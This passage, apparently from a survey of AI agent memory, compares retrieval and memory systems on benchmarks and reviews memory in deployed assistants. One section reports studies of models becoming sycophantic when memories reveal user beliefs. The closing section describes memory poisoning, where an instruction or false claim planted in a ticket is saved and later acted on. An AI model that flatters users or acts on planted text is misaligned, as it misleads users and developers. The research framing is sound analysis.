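
### Advice from a trained model

Some systems train a second model to write advice, so they don't need to search a store when a task arrives. *Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with a collection of short hints drawn from past trajectories and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce the right hint from a task description and the agent's first observation. This is a form of consolidation into the second model's weights, and the agent that performs the task does not change.

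A second round of training taught the hint model when not to give a hint. For each practice task, the agent tried once without a hint and several times with different hints. For example, if the attempt without a hint failed and three out of four attempts with hints succeeded, the average reward was 0 without a hint and 0.75 with one, ignoring a small penalty for length. Training then made the model more likely to give a hint in that situation, and to give hints like the three that worked. If the agent did better without hints, training made the model less likely to give one.

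With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, the trained hint model raised success on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, from 27.1% to 43.1%. Keyword search over the same hints raised it to only 31.4%, but the search returned a single hint, so it was a weak form of RAG. The hint model can adapt a stored hint to a new task. When a task asked for the top three items and the closest stored hint concerned the top two, the search returned advice to read two rows, while the hint model wrote advice to take three. The hint model gave no hint about 71% of the time on the easiest tasks and 13% on the hardest.

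The trained model keeps no record of particular events, so it is not an episodic memory. As with other knowledge stored in weights, a developer could not simply delete the source of bad advice. Wang, Wang and colleagues leave tracing hints to their sources for future work.

### Whether to keep the rule

Correct skills nearly doubled Qwen's success rate on AppWorld, which supports one part of the case for abstractions. Agents have more trouble writing such skills for themselves. In Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's ALFWorld tests, ExpeL lowered Llama's score from 29.3% without memory to 7.2%, but raised Qwen's from 70.4% to 88.0% and Gemma's from 72.7% to 96.7%. Llama may be worse at writing rules, at following them, or at both. Models stronger than these three might write rules worth keeping.

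Checking skills before saving them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 filtered new skills on WebShop, the agent that stored only abstractions improved from 38.7% to 46.0%. However, permanently adding the filtered skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. A skill can pass a model's review and still be wrong for a particular later task.

These comparisons barely test the claim that abstractions transfer better. The new tasks came from the same families as the training tasks, with different objects or products, so there was usually a similar trajectory to copy, which favours trajectories over abstractions. A rule should be most useful when no past task resembles the present one, as with the accountant's complaint about the February report.

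The billing agent could keep a rule for such cases, provided the rule links to the repair and the failed tests behind it. Before applying the rule, the agent could then check whether a free trial falls under the same accounting requirement. If the rule was wrong, the agent could write a better one from the trajectory, but it could not recover the failed tests from the rule alone.

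## Do memory systems beat plain retrieval and long context?

The company with the billing agent has three ways to give the agent access to its history. It could put the whole history in the context window and trust that windows will keep growing. It could keep the raw log outside the model and search it, which is raw-history RAG. Or it could install a memory system that extracts facts, writes summaries or builds a graph. A memory system usually costs the most to run, so there should be evidence that it works better than the simpler options.

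Pink and colleagues expect long context to fall short because it can't keep a memory available indefinitely, and ordinary RAG because it stores too little about when and why things happened. DeChant's distinction between remembering an event and knowing a fact suggests another objection to document RAG, that a collection of documents contains none of the agent's own past. This objection doesn't apply to raw-history RAG, which searches the agent's own log.

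### What the tests measure

Most tests of memory give a system a long text and then ask questions about it:

| Test | Material | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| EpBench | A synthetic book of about 103,000 tokens | 686 |
| EMemBench | An agent's own play in games | At least 1,280 |
| LoCoMo | Ten long conversations between two people | 1,540, without the trick questions |
| LongMemEval | Chats between a user and an assistant, from about 115,000 tokens | 500 |
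| MemoryAgentBench | Long texts from 14 sources | 2,071 |
| MEME | 100 histories in which facts change and depend on one another | 1,188 |

EpBench is the closest of these to a pure test of memory for events. Rajesh and colleagues' score of 0.85 out of 1 comes from one version of it. EMemBench is unusual because the agent has to remember its own actions. LoCoMo and LongMemEval test recall of conversations, including when things happened and which facts have changed. Published estimates of the average length of a LoCoMo conversation range from about 9,000 to 32,000 tokens, so a modern context window can easily hold one.

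MemoryAgentBench covers four abilities: finding a detail, learning a new task from examples in the text, understanding a long text as a whole, and settling conflicts between old and new information.

### RAW-RAG: a plain search with a reranker

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well a plain search performs on four of these tests. Its system, RAW-RAG, keeps each conversation word for word, with its dates, and cuts it into windows of 256 tokens that overlap by 32. No language model processes the text in advance. For each question, the software finds the 128 windows with the closest embeddings, and a reranker keeps the best 15. The reader, the language model that writes the answer, must work out from those 15 which facts are current.

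Bao and colleagues compared RAW-RAG with 12 memory systems, though not with all of them on every test. The table gives the percentage scores of RAW-RAG, the best memory system, and a reader that received the full history:

| Test and reader | RAW-RAG | Best memory system | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 89.07 | 88.12 (MemMachine) | 72.30 |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.70 | 93.05 (EverMemOS) | 80.60 |
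| LongMemEval, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.53 | 87.40 (Memora) | 65.60 |
| MEME, GPT-4o-mini | 39.30 | 37.06 (MemMachine) | 29.31 |
| MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.19 | 44.71 (MemMachine) | 63.17 |
| MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | 48.32 | 43.84 (Memora) | Too long |
| MemoryAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.41 | 47.88 (Memora) | Too long |

RAW-RAG beat every memory system in six of the seven rows. MemMachine, which beat it in the other, also keeps the raw conversation.

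Several of these wins are too small to matter. On LongMemEval, 0.13 points is less than one question out of 500. Memora also did better there on the questions where memory for events should help most, scoring 97.4% against RAW-RAG's 91.0% on facts that had changed and 89.5% against 81.5% on questions about time. RAW-RAG made up the difference on questions about a single chat. When Bao and colleagues gave RAW-RAG a different embedding model and reranker, its score on questions about time rose to 90.0% and its overall score to 89.9%, so better search let it match Memora on time but not on changed facts.

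RAW-RAG's lead on MemoryAgentBench is larger, but most of it comes from the reranker. Without the reranker, its score with GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.32 to 44.40, barely above Memora's. Some of the memory systems might improve as much with the same reranker. Window size made little difference, and neither did the number of windows given to the reader, as long as it was between 5 and 60. With 120 windows, the score fell by 14.57 points.

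### What extra processing added

Bao and colleagues also added common features of memory systems to RAW-RAG, one at a time, and tested each version on MemoryAgentBench. Every feature lowered the score. Searching a graph as well as the text reduced it by 5.78 points. Adding summaries reduced it by 5.81, mostly on questions about conflicting information. Indexing short, separate facts reduced it by 19.62.

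The fact version did worst on learning from examples, where its score fell from 47.68 to 15.37. A model can learn a task from a worked example only if it sees the input and the answer together, and splitting the example into facts can separate them. Splitting could also separate the billing agent's patch from the tests that patch failed.

This experiment probably exaggerates the harm of extracting facts. The version that used extracted facts scored 28.70 overall, while Mem0, which also extracts facts, scored 41.28 on the same test. A well-designed extraction step therefore loses much less than the one Bao and colleagues built, although Mem0 still scored seven points below plain search.

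Another experiment tested whether memory systems had lost information, which better search could not recover, or had merely failed to find it. For questions from MEME, the researchers used the answer key to pick the most useful entries from each system's whole store, then gave them to GPT-4o-mini. The model scored 61.60 with the original passages, about 57.5 with entries from RAW-RAG and MemMachine, and considerably less with entries from the five systems that had rewritten the conversation. Rewriting can't explain the whole gap, because the model also scored lower with RAW-RAG's entries than with the original passages.

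### How often Mem0 changes a memory

Supporters of memory systems often argue that software has to correct or delete old entries to keep the store from filling with outdated facts. Bao and colleagues examined how often Mem0 corrected or deleted entries. They studied a version that could still update and delete memories, unlike the one Mem0 released in April 2026.

On LoCoMo, Mem0 made 33,902 decisions about what to write. Only 4.39% were updates or deletions, and many of those were duplicates or badly formed. Only 1.90% of all decisions, or about 640, changed or removed a stored memory. On LongMemEval, 1.34% of 428,858 decisions did. Mem0's accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 67.36% to 69.42% when the researchers made it add new facts instead of updating old ones and ignore its decisions to delete.

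The audit shows that updating contributed nothing to Mem0's score on LoCoMo. This is weaker evidence about other uses, because most facts in LoCoMo's conversations may never change. Mem0 would have more to update for a research group that revises its significance threshold every month, for example.

### The cost of writing memories

RAW-RAG is much faster to set up because it doesn't call a language model for each message. Bao and colleagues gave several systems a single conversation of 1,710 messages and nearly a million tokens. RAW-RAG stored it in 20 minutes. MemOS, the next fastest to finish, took 3.25 hours, and Memora took almost 27 hours.

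In a smaller comparison, Mem0 searched faster than RAW-RAG, taking 1.1 seconds per question instead of about 2.3. A company that stores little and asks many questions might therefore prefer Mem0 despite its slower setup, if the answers were equally good.

### When reading everything works better

In one comparison, on MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading the full history scored 19.98 points higher than RAW-RAG and 18.46 points higher than the best memory system.

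Much of this gap comes from questions in which one change implies another. Suppose a user tells an assistant that she always stays at the hotel nearest her client's office, which is the Grand. Weeks later she mentions that the client has moved across town. If she then asks the assistant to book her usual hotel, the Grand is the wrong answer. But the message about the move doesn't mention a hotel, so a search for her usual hotel may well miss it.

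On questions of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82% when it received only the relevant passages in chronological order, and 48% when it read the full history. It scored 4% with RAW-RAG, and no more than 10% with any memory system. The billing agent faces a similar problem with the accountant's complaint about the February report, because the record that explains the complaint is about renewals.

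Long context has this advantage only with a capable model. GPT-4o-mini scored 4% on the same questions with the full history and 2% with just the relevant passages, so finding the passages was not its main difficulty. It is an old model, and its results probably understate how well long context works.

All of RAW-RAG's tests involve answering questions about conversations or other texts. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how the system would perform when an agent has to act.

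### Questions about an agent's own work

An agent's log differs from a conversation because it contains code, tables and web pages, and because each action affects what happens next. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2026) has 2,496 questions about real logs from six kinds of work, including web browsing, software engineering and games. The logs average 57,000 tokens. A typical question might be which step returned the agent to an earlier page, and how often it had scrolled before that.

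The researchers then checked whether systems that answered such questions well also helped an agent finish tasks. They gave the same agent different memories in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, and in Spider2, where it has to write database queries. All the results in the table come from Qwen3-32B:

| Memory | Questions about logs | TextWorld tasks | Spider2 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | 57.2% | 51.5% | 26.2% |
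| Full history | 51.8% | 47.5% | 23.5% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 44.8% | 27.5% | 23.8% |
| Plain embedding search | 42.3% | 37.5% | 21.4% |
| MemoryBank | 34.0% | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 30.0% | 15.6% |

Reading the full history beat plain embedding search in all three columns. It also beat every memory system except AMA-Agent, apart from a narrow loss to HippoRAG 2 on Spider2. AMA-Agent, which Zhao and colleagues designed themselves, builds a graph of which actions caused which changes, and can run keyword searches when its first search doesn't return enough.

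AMA-Agent lost its lead when other researchers tested it. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran it on three of the six kinds of log, also with Qwen3-32B. It averaged 21%, compared with 35% for reading the full history. The teams may have used different settings or questions, but a result that reverses like this is weak support for the more complex design.

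When the history is long enough, a system can't read all of it. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains logs of agents using websites and 451 questions about what an experienced user of those sites would know, such as how to complete a common task or which button doesn't do what it appears to. The smaller version has 100 logs and 25 million tokens, and the larger has about 500 logs and 115 million tokens. Many of the questions can be answered only from logs of failed attempts, which is a reason to keep those logs.

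The same model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered every question, using whatever evidence each method found:

| Method | Smaller version | Larger version | Time per search, smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of raw log slices | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 s |
| The same, with notes on each log | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 s |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 27 s |
| Codex, searching the logs as files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177 s |
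| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108 s |

Plain search did worst, and adding written notes improved it by about eight points. AgentRunbook-R, Wu and colleagues' own RAG system, searches raw slices, descriptions of events and general notes separately. Removing the raw slices lowered its accuracy on the larger version from 57.0% to 33.5%, while removing the notes lowered it to 49.9%. These results favour keeping abstractions alongside the raw record, although doing so did not help in Bao and colleagues' tests. One explanation is that a note about how a website works can combine evidence from many steps, while most questions about a conversation depend on a few sentences.

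The best results came from coding agents that looked through the raw files, decided what to open next and searched again. AgentRunbook-C is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with added instructions, search tools and file summaries. Codex and AgentRunbook-C both ran their searches with GPT-5.4-mini, while the RAG systems used the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so the stronger model may account for part of the coding agents' advantage.

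### Tests in which the agent has to act

An agent can recall a fact when asked and still fail to use it in its work. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a test of whether memory helps an agent act. Each of its 701 tasks is a chain of subtasks in separate sessions, with later subtasks depending on earlier ones. For example, an agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in the next. Other tasks involve planning a trip for a growing group, searching the web with more and more conditions, or proving a result in mathematics or physics from earlier steps.

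The table shows a selection of the results, all with GPT-5-mini as the agent. The shopping column gives the share of purchases the agent got right, and the next three give the share of whole tasks it completed:

| Memory | Shopping | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | Average task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embedding search | 55% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 56% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 17% |
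| GraphRAG | 52% | 4% | 23% | 60% | 17% |
| Full history | 58% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
| Letta | 50% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 14% |
| Mem0 | 45% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| ReasoningBank | 27% | 10% | 13% | 35% | 12% |

The averages are low because they include shopping and travel, where GPT-5-mini completed almost no whole tasks with any kind of memory. Plain embedding search had the highest average and the dedicated memory systems had the lowest, which broadly agrees with Bao and colleagues' ranking. But the lead is fragile because only 20 physics tasks make up a fifth of the average, so solving one more raises it by a full point.

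Most of the difference between embedding search and the full history comes from web search. A single chain of searches can produce more than 120,000 tokens, and the agent did much better when it received only a selection. Mem0 also did well on web search. In mathematics and physics, however, all five dedicated memory systems did worse than the full history, so He and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that external memory helps in both web search and formal reasoning.

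He et al. suggest two reasons why memory systems help so little. Their entries are often shortened or out of order, while a model is used to reading a complete record. The agent has also not been trained to search a particular memory or use what it returns. In tasks that reuse an exact detail, such as the time of a booked dinner, agents that searched the raw record kept going for longer than those that relied on condensed memories.

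Chen and colleagues' June 2026 comparison covers the widest range of uses. They tested seven memory systems, the full history, and a search agent called DCI-Lite, which keeps the raw text in files and lets the model search and read them freely. The tests included conversations, a large collection of documents, agents' logs and live tasks. DCI-Lite had the best average rank, at 3.67, followed by the full history at 4.00 and HippoRAG at 4.17. The other memory systems ranged from 5.11 to 7.33. The comparison didn't include plain embedding search, so we can't tell whether DCI-Lite's repeated searching improves on it enough to justify the extra work.

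The ranking changed between tasks. On LoCoMo, which fits in the context window, DCI-Lite scored 16.5 points lower than giving the model the full history. On questions about a collection of 9,811 passages, which doesn't fit, DCI-Lite scored 29.5 points higher.

On live tasks, Chen and colleagues found that most differences could have been due to chance. In the exceptions, the full history did best on household tasks in ALFWorld, scoring 46.7% compared with 31.7% to 43.3% for the other methods, but worst on MemoryArena's travel tasks.

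To find out why memory systems did badly on agents' logs, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge whether the answers to 60 questions were still in each system's store. HippoRAG had kept enough to answer only 10% of them, because its graph of names and relations leaves out step numbers and actions. PlugMem, which also stores the raw log, had kept enough for 98% but answered few correctly. It searches once and returns a short note, and the model can't retrieve more if the note omits a detail it needs. Keeping the raw record is therefore necessary for such questions but not sufficient.

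*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) compares five models on 161 service tasks, such as making a reservation for a returning customer. It uses only one memory system, so it can't rank memory systems against each other. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, completed 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48% all three times.

The models' most common mistake was assuming that information from past sessions was still true. They might skip checking a customer's membership benefits because an earlier conversation had mentioned them. The scoring sometimes overstates the harm, since a skipped check counts as a failure even if the reservation is correct. But better recall would not prevent the mistake. The billing agent could remember last month's repair perfectly and still go wrong if the accounting rule had changed since.

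### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Many memory systems looked good because their designers compared them with a poor version of RAG. Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier papers and found that the RAG baselines in several of them used large chunks, retrieved very few chunks, or had no reranker. In the paper on Nemori, a memory system, Nemori scored 74.4% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini and RAG scored only 30.2%. In Mem0's paper, RAG scored 61.0% with the same model. RAW-RAG scored 85.8% when Bao and colleagues asked it for similarly short answers.

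Scores for the memory systems vary almost as much. Zep, another commercial system, has scored from 58.5% to 81.1% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, depending on who ran the test. Mem0's published overall score is 66.88%, but Bao and colleagues calculate that its results by question type would give 62.14%. Their main table also takes many scores from other papers, including the full-history scores on LoCoMo, which came from a test that asked for short answers. As a result, RAW-RAG's lead over long context looks a few points larger in the table than it was under matching conditions.

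The choice of reader model can also change the ranking. On MEME, using the full history did much worse than RAW-RAG with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, but much better than RAW-RAG with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Comparisons that used only older models may therefore not hold for an agent built on a current one.

The grading method can also change the result. In most of these tests, a language model judges whether an answer is correct. With GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, RAW-RAG beat Nemori on LoCoMo by 90.9% to 79.4% under this method, but Nemori won by 53.4 to 49.6 when answers were scored on how many words they shared with the correct ones. Word overlap can penalise a correct answer that uses different words, so the model's judgment is probably more accurate, though a lenient model may also accept a vague answer. Tasks with a checkable result, such as whether the billing agent's patch passes the accounting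 tests, avoid this problem.

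## Memory in deployed assistants: outdated, misattributed and overused

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all carry information from one conversation to the next. Most of what they store is about the user, whereas the billing agent's memory records its own repairs. When that user information is wrong or comes up in the wrong context, users get advice that fits someone else or their own past circumstances.

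### What each assistant keeps

ChatGPT began saving short notes in April 2024, mostly when a user asked it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published on 4 June 2026, introduced a more capable version of this process and a summary of the results that users can correct. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, ChatGPT can also use past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It looks for this material only when it seems likely to improve a response. Users can delete saved memories, switch memory off or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. A list of sources may appear under an answer, but OpenAI warns that it may be incomplete.

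Claude has two separate memory mechanisms, saved files and chat search. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude has since 25 August 2026 saved short files on individual topics during a chat instead of summarising the conversation afterwards. Users can read, edit or delete each file. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats and cite the ones it used. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of November 2026, adds that users can turn memory off for a single chat, pause it or erase it. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, but Claude saves information about topics such as health, religion and politics only if the user opts in.

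Gemini users can save facts, such as that they don't own a car, and edit or delete them later (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, August 2026). Gemini has also used past chats since February 2025 (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). In January 2026 Google added Personal Intelligence, which can search Gmail, Photos, YouTube history and other Google data the user chooses to connect. For example, it could find a hotel booking in an email and suggest restaurants nearby. By March 2026, subscribers could turn Personal Intelligence off for one chat or ask Gemini to redo an answer without personalisation.

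Copilot for personal accounts remembers details such as a user's name, interests and goals. As of August 2026, users could ask "What do you know about me?", tell Copilot to forget an item, delete all its memories or switch memory off. For work accounts, Microsoft planned to introduce personalisation based on chat history between mid-September and late October 2026.

Past chats are episodes in the functional sense, and ChatGPT, Gemini and the paid versions of Claude can refer back to them. Anthropic describes Claude's chat search as RAG, so it is a form of raw-history RAG. ChatGPT's summary, Claude's topic files and Gemini's saved facts are profiles, which are closer to semantic memory. Microsoft describes the personal Copilot's memory mainly as a profile, although users can still read their old conversations.

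A fact is harder to remove when an assistant has both kinds of memory. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat can leave behind a memory that the assistant made from it. In March 2026, a Gemini user who wanted it to forget a fact from an email had to delete every chat that mentioned the fact and disconnect Gmail.

### Facts that are no longer true

Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* reported in May 2026 that Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, had told a chatbot about his wife and three children. He later had to tell it that the couple had separated so that it would leave her out of plans for a trip. Google warns that Gemini may make similar mistakes, such as suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or recommending a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal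 Intelligence*).

Profiles are prone to going out of date because an entry such as "married" can remain after it stops being true. Thurrott quotes OpenAI admitting in June 2026 that ChatGPT's older saved memories could include both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Murshed found that when a store held both the old and new versions of a real fact, a similarity search returned the old one 53% of the time.

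Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, measured how much outdated information memory systems reuse. They simulated conversations between an assistant and ten invented professionals. Over a simulated three months, each user had about 2,000 sessions and gave the assistant about 1,170 pieces of information to add, update or delete. Updates and deletions made up 37% of these. The systems then had to recall information, reason from it or recommend something. Uddin and colleagues scored each answer with a formula that penalises outdated information:

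score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − A))

P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, A is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. Suppose an answer should use three current facts and avoid one outdated one. If it uses all four, P is 1, A is 0 and λ is 0.25, so the answer scores 0.75, whereas a test that checked only for the current facts would give it full marks.

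Before the penalty, six memory systems averaged 49 out of 100 on a week of conversations and 34 on three months. The penalty removed 6 points (about an eighth) from the one-week score and 10 points (more than a quarter) from the three-month score. Part of this increase could come from the formula, because a longer history can contain more outdated facts, which would increase λ.

Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 errors from each task, all made by the best memory system for that task. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system recommended a historical biography. In the other two tasks, the main problem was that the search found only some of the necessary information. All six systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, and a newer model might make better use of the same entries.

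### Facts about somebody else

Hindustan Times gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot about a child's ADHD symptoms and, weeks later, gets productivity advice meant for someone with attention difficulties. In another example, one person works on a résumé using a shared account, and the chatbot later suggests job-search steps to somebody else. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a user who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini might infer that he loves golf, when he goes there only out of love for his son.

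In the first example, the assistant has lost track of whom the question was about. If the profile contains only "interested in ADHD", it doesn't show whose symptoms the user meant. The original chat would show this if the parent had mentioned the child.

Keeping the original record does not always help. Venkatachary describes a user who bought heavy metal tickets as a birthday present for a brother. The receipt shows who paid but not who likes the music, so the model could quote it accurately and still recommend the wrong concerts. These examples come from a newspaper and from Google, and neither source reports how often such mistakes happen.

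### True facts in the wrong place

Once Del Rosario's chatbot had his divorce in memory, it kept mentioning the subject. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be overstretching him. When he complained about a bad day at work, it linked his stress to the divorce. When he was looking for a restaurant on holiday, it reminded him that he was trying to lose weight, though he had no plans to diet on the trip. Another user, Mike Taylor, had mentioned that he was a British expatriate. His chatbot recommended a bar for a "proper pint", although he had moved to the United States partly for American bars.

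Google calls the overuse of remembered details "tunnel vision". In Venkatachary's example, Gemini plans a user's whole trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. In the Tom's Guide article *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a journalist describes asking for a chicken recipe and getting an answer that mentioned her upcoming book fair.

Users can see these intrusions, but memory can also affect an answer without being mentioned. Someone who once mentioned money worries might later get career advice that favours higher pay over a better fit, and have no obvious reason to suspect that memory had affected it.

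Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 language models on 500 cases. Each case gave the model a list of 4 to 16 facts about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, facts from an unrelated part of the user's life should not have influenced the answer. In another 200, the facts included a belief or personal trait, and the question called for an objective answer. The remaining 100 checked whether the model used a memory that really was relevant. The table gives failure rates for a selection of models:

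| Model | Used an unrelated fact | Deferred to the user's beliefs or traits | Missed a useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Replacing the user's memories with another user's cut the first kind of failure to between a half and a twelfth of its usual rate, so the models were responding to the particular facts in the list. The models failed most often, in about 61% of cases, when a question about health was combined with memories of the user's education.

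These figures overstate how often memory goes wrong in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find cases that made models fail, then kept the most effective ones. They also counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad. A model that failed in 53% of cases could therefore have given bad answers as little as 18% of the time. The researchers consider the questions about beliefs close to real use, but they selected those cases in the same way. They also tested the models with a realistic set of instructions instead of testing the finished products.

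### Whether memory makes assistants too agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Memory could make it worse by giving the model information about the user's beliefs before the user asks anything. In PersistBench, the models became much less sycophantic when Pulipaka and colleagues removed the memories, although some sycophancy remained.

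Several other studies find that information about the user can make models more sycophantic, though the size of the effect varies. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links profiles built from past conversations to more agreement with the user. The effect did not appear in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at writing profiles, and GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic when it received context about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), all 14 models tested agreed inappropriately more often when a profile that matched the user came directly before a question. Putting 32,000 tokens of conversation between the profile and the question weakened the effect. Conversation related to the user, without a profile, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by only 1.70 to 2.55 percentage points.

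How a system stores a conversation also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five language models, comparing three memory systems with giving the model the earlier chats. The memory systems made the models more sycophantic, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. One possible reason is that extraction leaves out the user's doubts. A user might write "I think this supplement helps, but I haven't checked", and the system might save "believes the supplement helps". This is another argument for keeping the original record.

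Models may also respond to the presence of a profile more than to its details. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 57.8% of sycophantic cases came from questions that produced sycophancy with at least three-quarters of the user profiles, while only 5.5% came from questions that did so with a quarter or fewer. This pattern could also arise if some questions invite agreement whoever asks them.

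*OP-Bench* (2026) also tests for memory-specific sycophancy, where a model confirms a past event that isn't in its memory store. If a user asks about "the hotel you recommended last month" and no such conversation took place, the assistant should say so.

### What memory improves

Del Rosario still values his chatbot's memory when it works. It remembers that his children need car seats on a road trip, and after his mother's death and the divorce, it is sometimes the only thing with a full picture of his life. OpenAI's main example is a photographer who asks what to buy for an underwater flash. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but can recommend a compatible part when it remembers the photographer's camera, housing and flashes.

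OpenAI also reports gains on its own tests. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its score for following the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These figures compare two versions of ChatGPT's memory, so they don't measure how much memory helps compared with having none.

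Uddin and colleagues provide a comparison closer to that. On recall tasks, the memory systems averaged about 40 out of 100, even though they used an older model to write their answers. Language models that received as much of the conversation as they could fit averaged about 22. On recommendations, the language models did slightly better, scoring 48 without extra reasoning and 51 with it, compared with 46 for the memory systems. A recommendation can succeed with a general sense of the user's tastes, without the specific details needed to recall a list of tasks.

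### Remedies and what is known about them

OpenAI deals with outdated facts mainly by rewriting them. When a trip ends, ChatGPT's background process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". On OpenAI's tests of questions whose answers depend on time, accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, so about a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Automatic rewriting can also frustrate people who want fixed entries. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that the change disrupted saved memories they had used as settings. As of October 2026, some users could switch back to the older list.

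Expiry dates are simpler. Anthropic does something similar for organisations that set their own retention period, deleting most memory entries that haven't been updated within that period. But facts go out of date at different rates. A holiday plan should expire within weeks, but a food allergy shouldn't expire at all. Weighting recent memories more heavily also makes an old allergy less likely to be retrieved, as it does the billing agent's old repair.

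*STALE* (2026) proposes deciding whether each memory is still valid, archiving outdated ones and limiting which memories can affect an answer. However, a wrong decision could make the assistant ignore a preference the user still has.

Blocking a topic is the most direct remedy for a case like Del Rosario's. ChatGPT has a "Don't mention this again" option, and Google told the newspaper in May 2026 that it had introduced a similar control. OpenAI says only that its option reduces future references, and the original chat remains. Users also have to notice a problem before they can block the topic, so this won't help the person whose money worries affect the career advice they get without their knowledge.

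An assistant can also ask for permission. Claude asks before it saves anything on sensitive topics, and ChatGPT lets users choose whether a temporary chat may draw on existing memories. Neither step checks whether a memory suits the question at hand, such as whether a diet still applies on holiday. Users would soon tire of being asked every time, which is a reason to look for automatic filters.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested two such filters. The first kept only memories whose similarity to the question passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut the use of unrelated facts from 50% of cases to none, and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the models failed to use helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%, so the filter had done little more than disable memory. The second filter had a language model choose which memories to include. It reduced the use of unrelated facts from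 50% to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy barely changed, perhaps because a user's belief about a subject looks relevant to a question about it.

Better instructions produced a more useful balance. The most successful version told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. An optimisation program generated these instructions from 20 cases of each kind in PersistBench, so they may work less well on other questions.

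Some users divide what assistants remember about them. Del Rosario now uses different chatbots for different parts of his life, and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive. Claude and ChatGPT can provide similar separation within one account by restricting a project to its own memory. This prevents an assistant from mentioning a user's divorce in answers about work, but it can also mean that a travel plan doesn't account for the children's car seats.

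## Planted memories and private data

An assistant's memory can also be wrong because an attacker planted false information in it, which researchers call memory poisoning. The attacker doesn't have to break into the memory store, because an assistant that reads emails, web pages and shared documents for its user may save some of what it reads, including claims and instructions from strangers.

### Why storing the text makes it more dangerous

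A language model receives user requests and document contents as text in the same context window, so it can mistake an instruction in a document for a user's request. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Without memory, the injected text can affect the model only while it is in the context window, and its effect normally ends with the session.

Planted text saved to memory can have no effect for weeks and then change what the assistant does in an unrelated task. Suppose a customer's support ticket contains a false statement about how the company handles refunds, and the billing agent saves it as a fact. A month later, a developer asks for a change to the refund code, and the memory search returns the statement because it matches the topic. The developer never saw the ticket, and unless the store recorded a source, the entry looks just like facts developers supplied.

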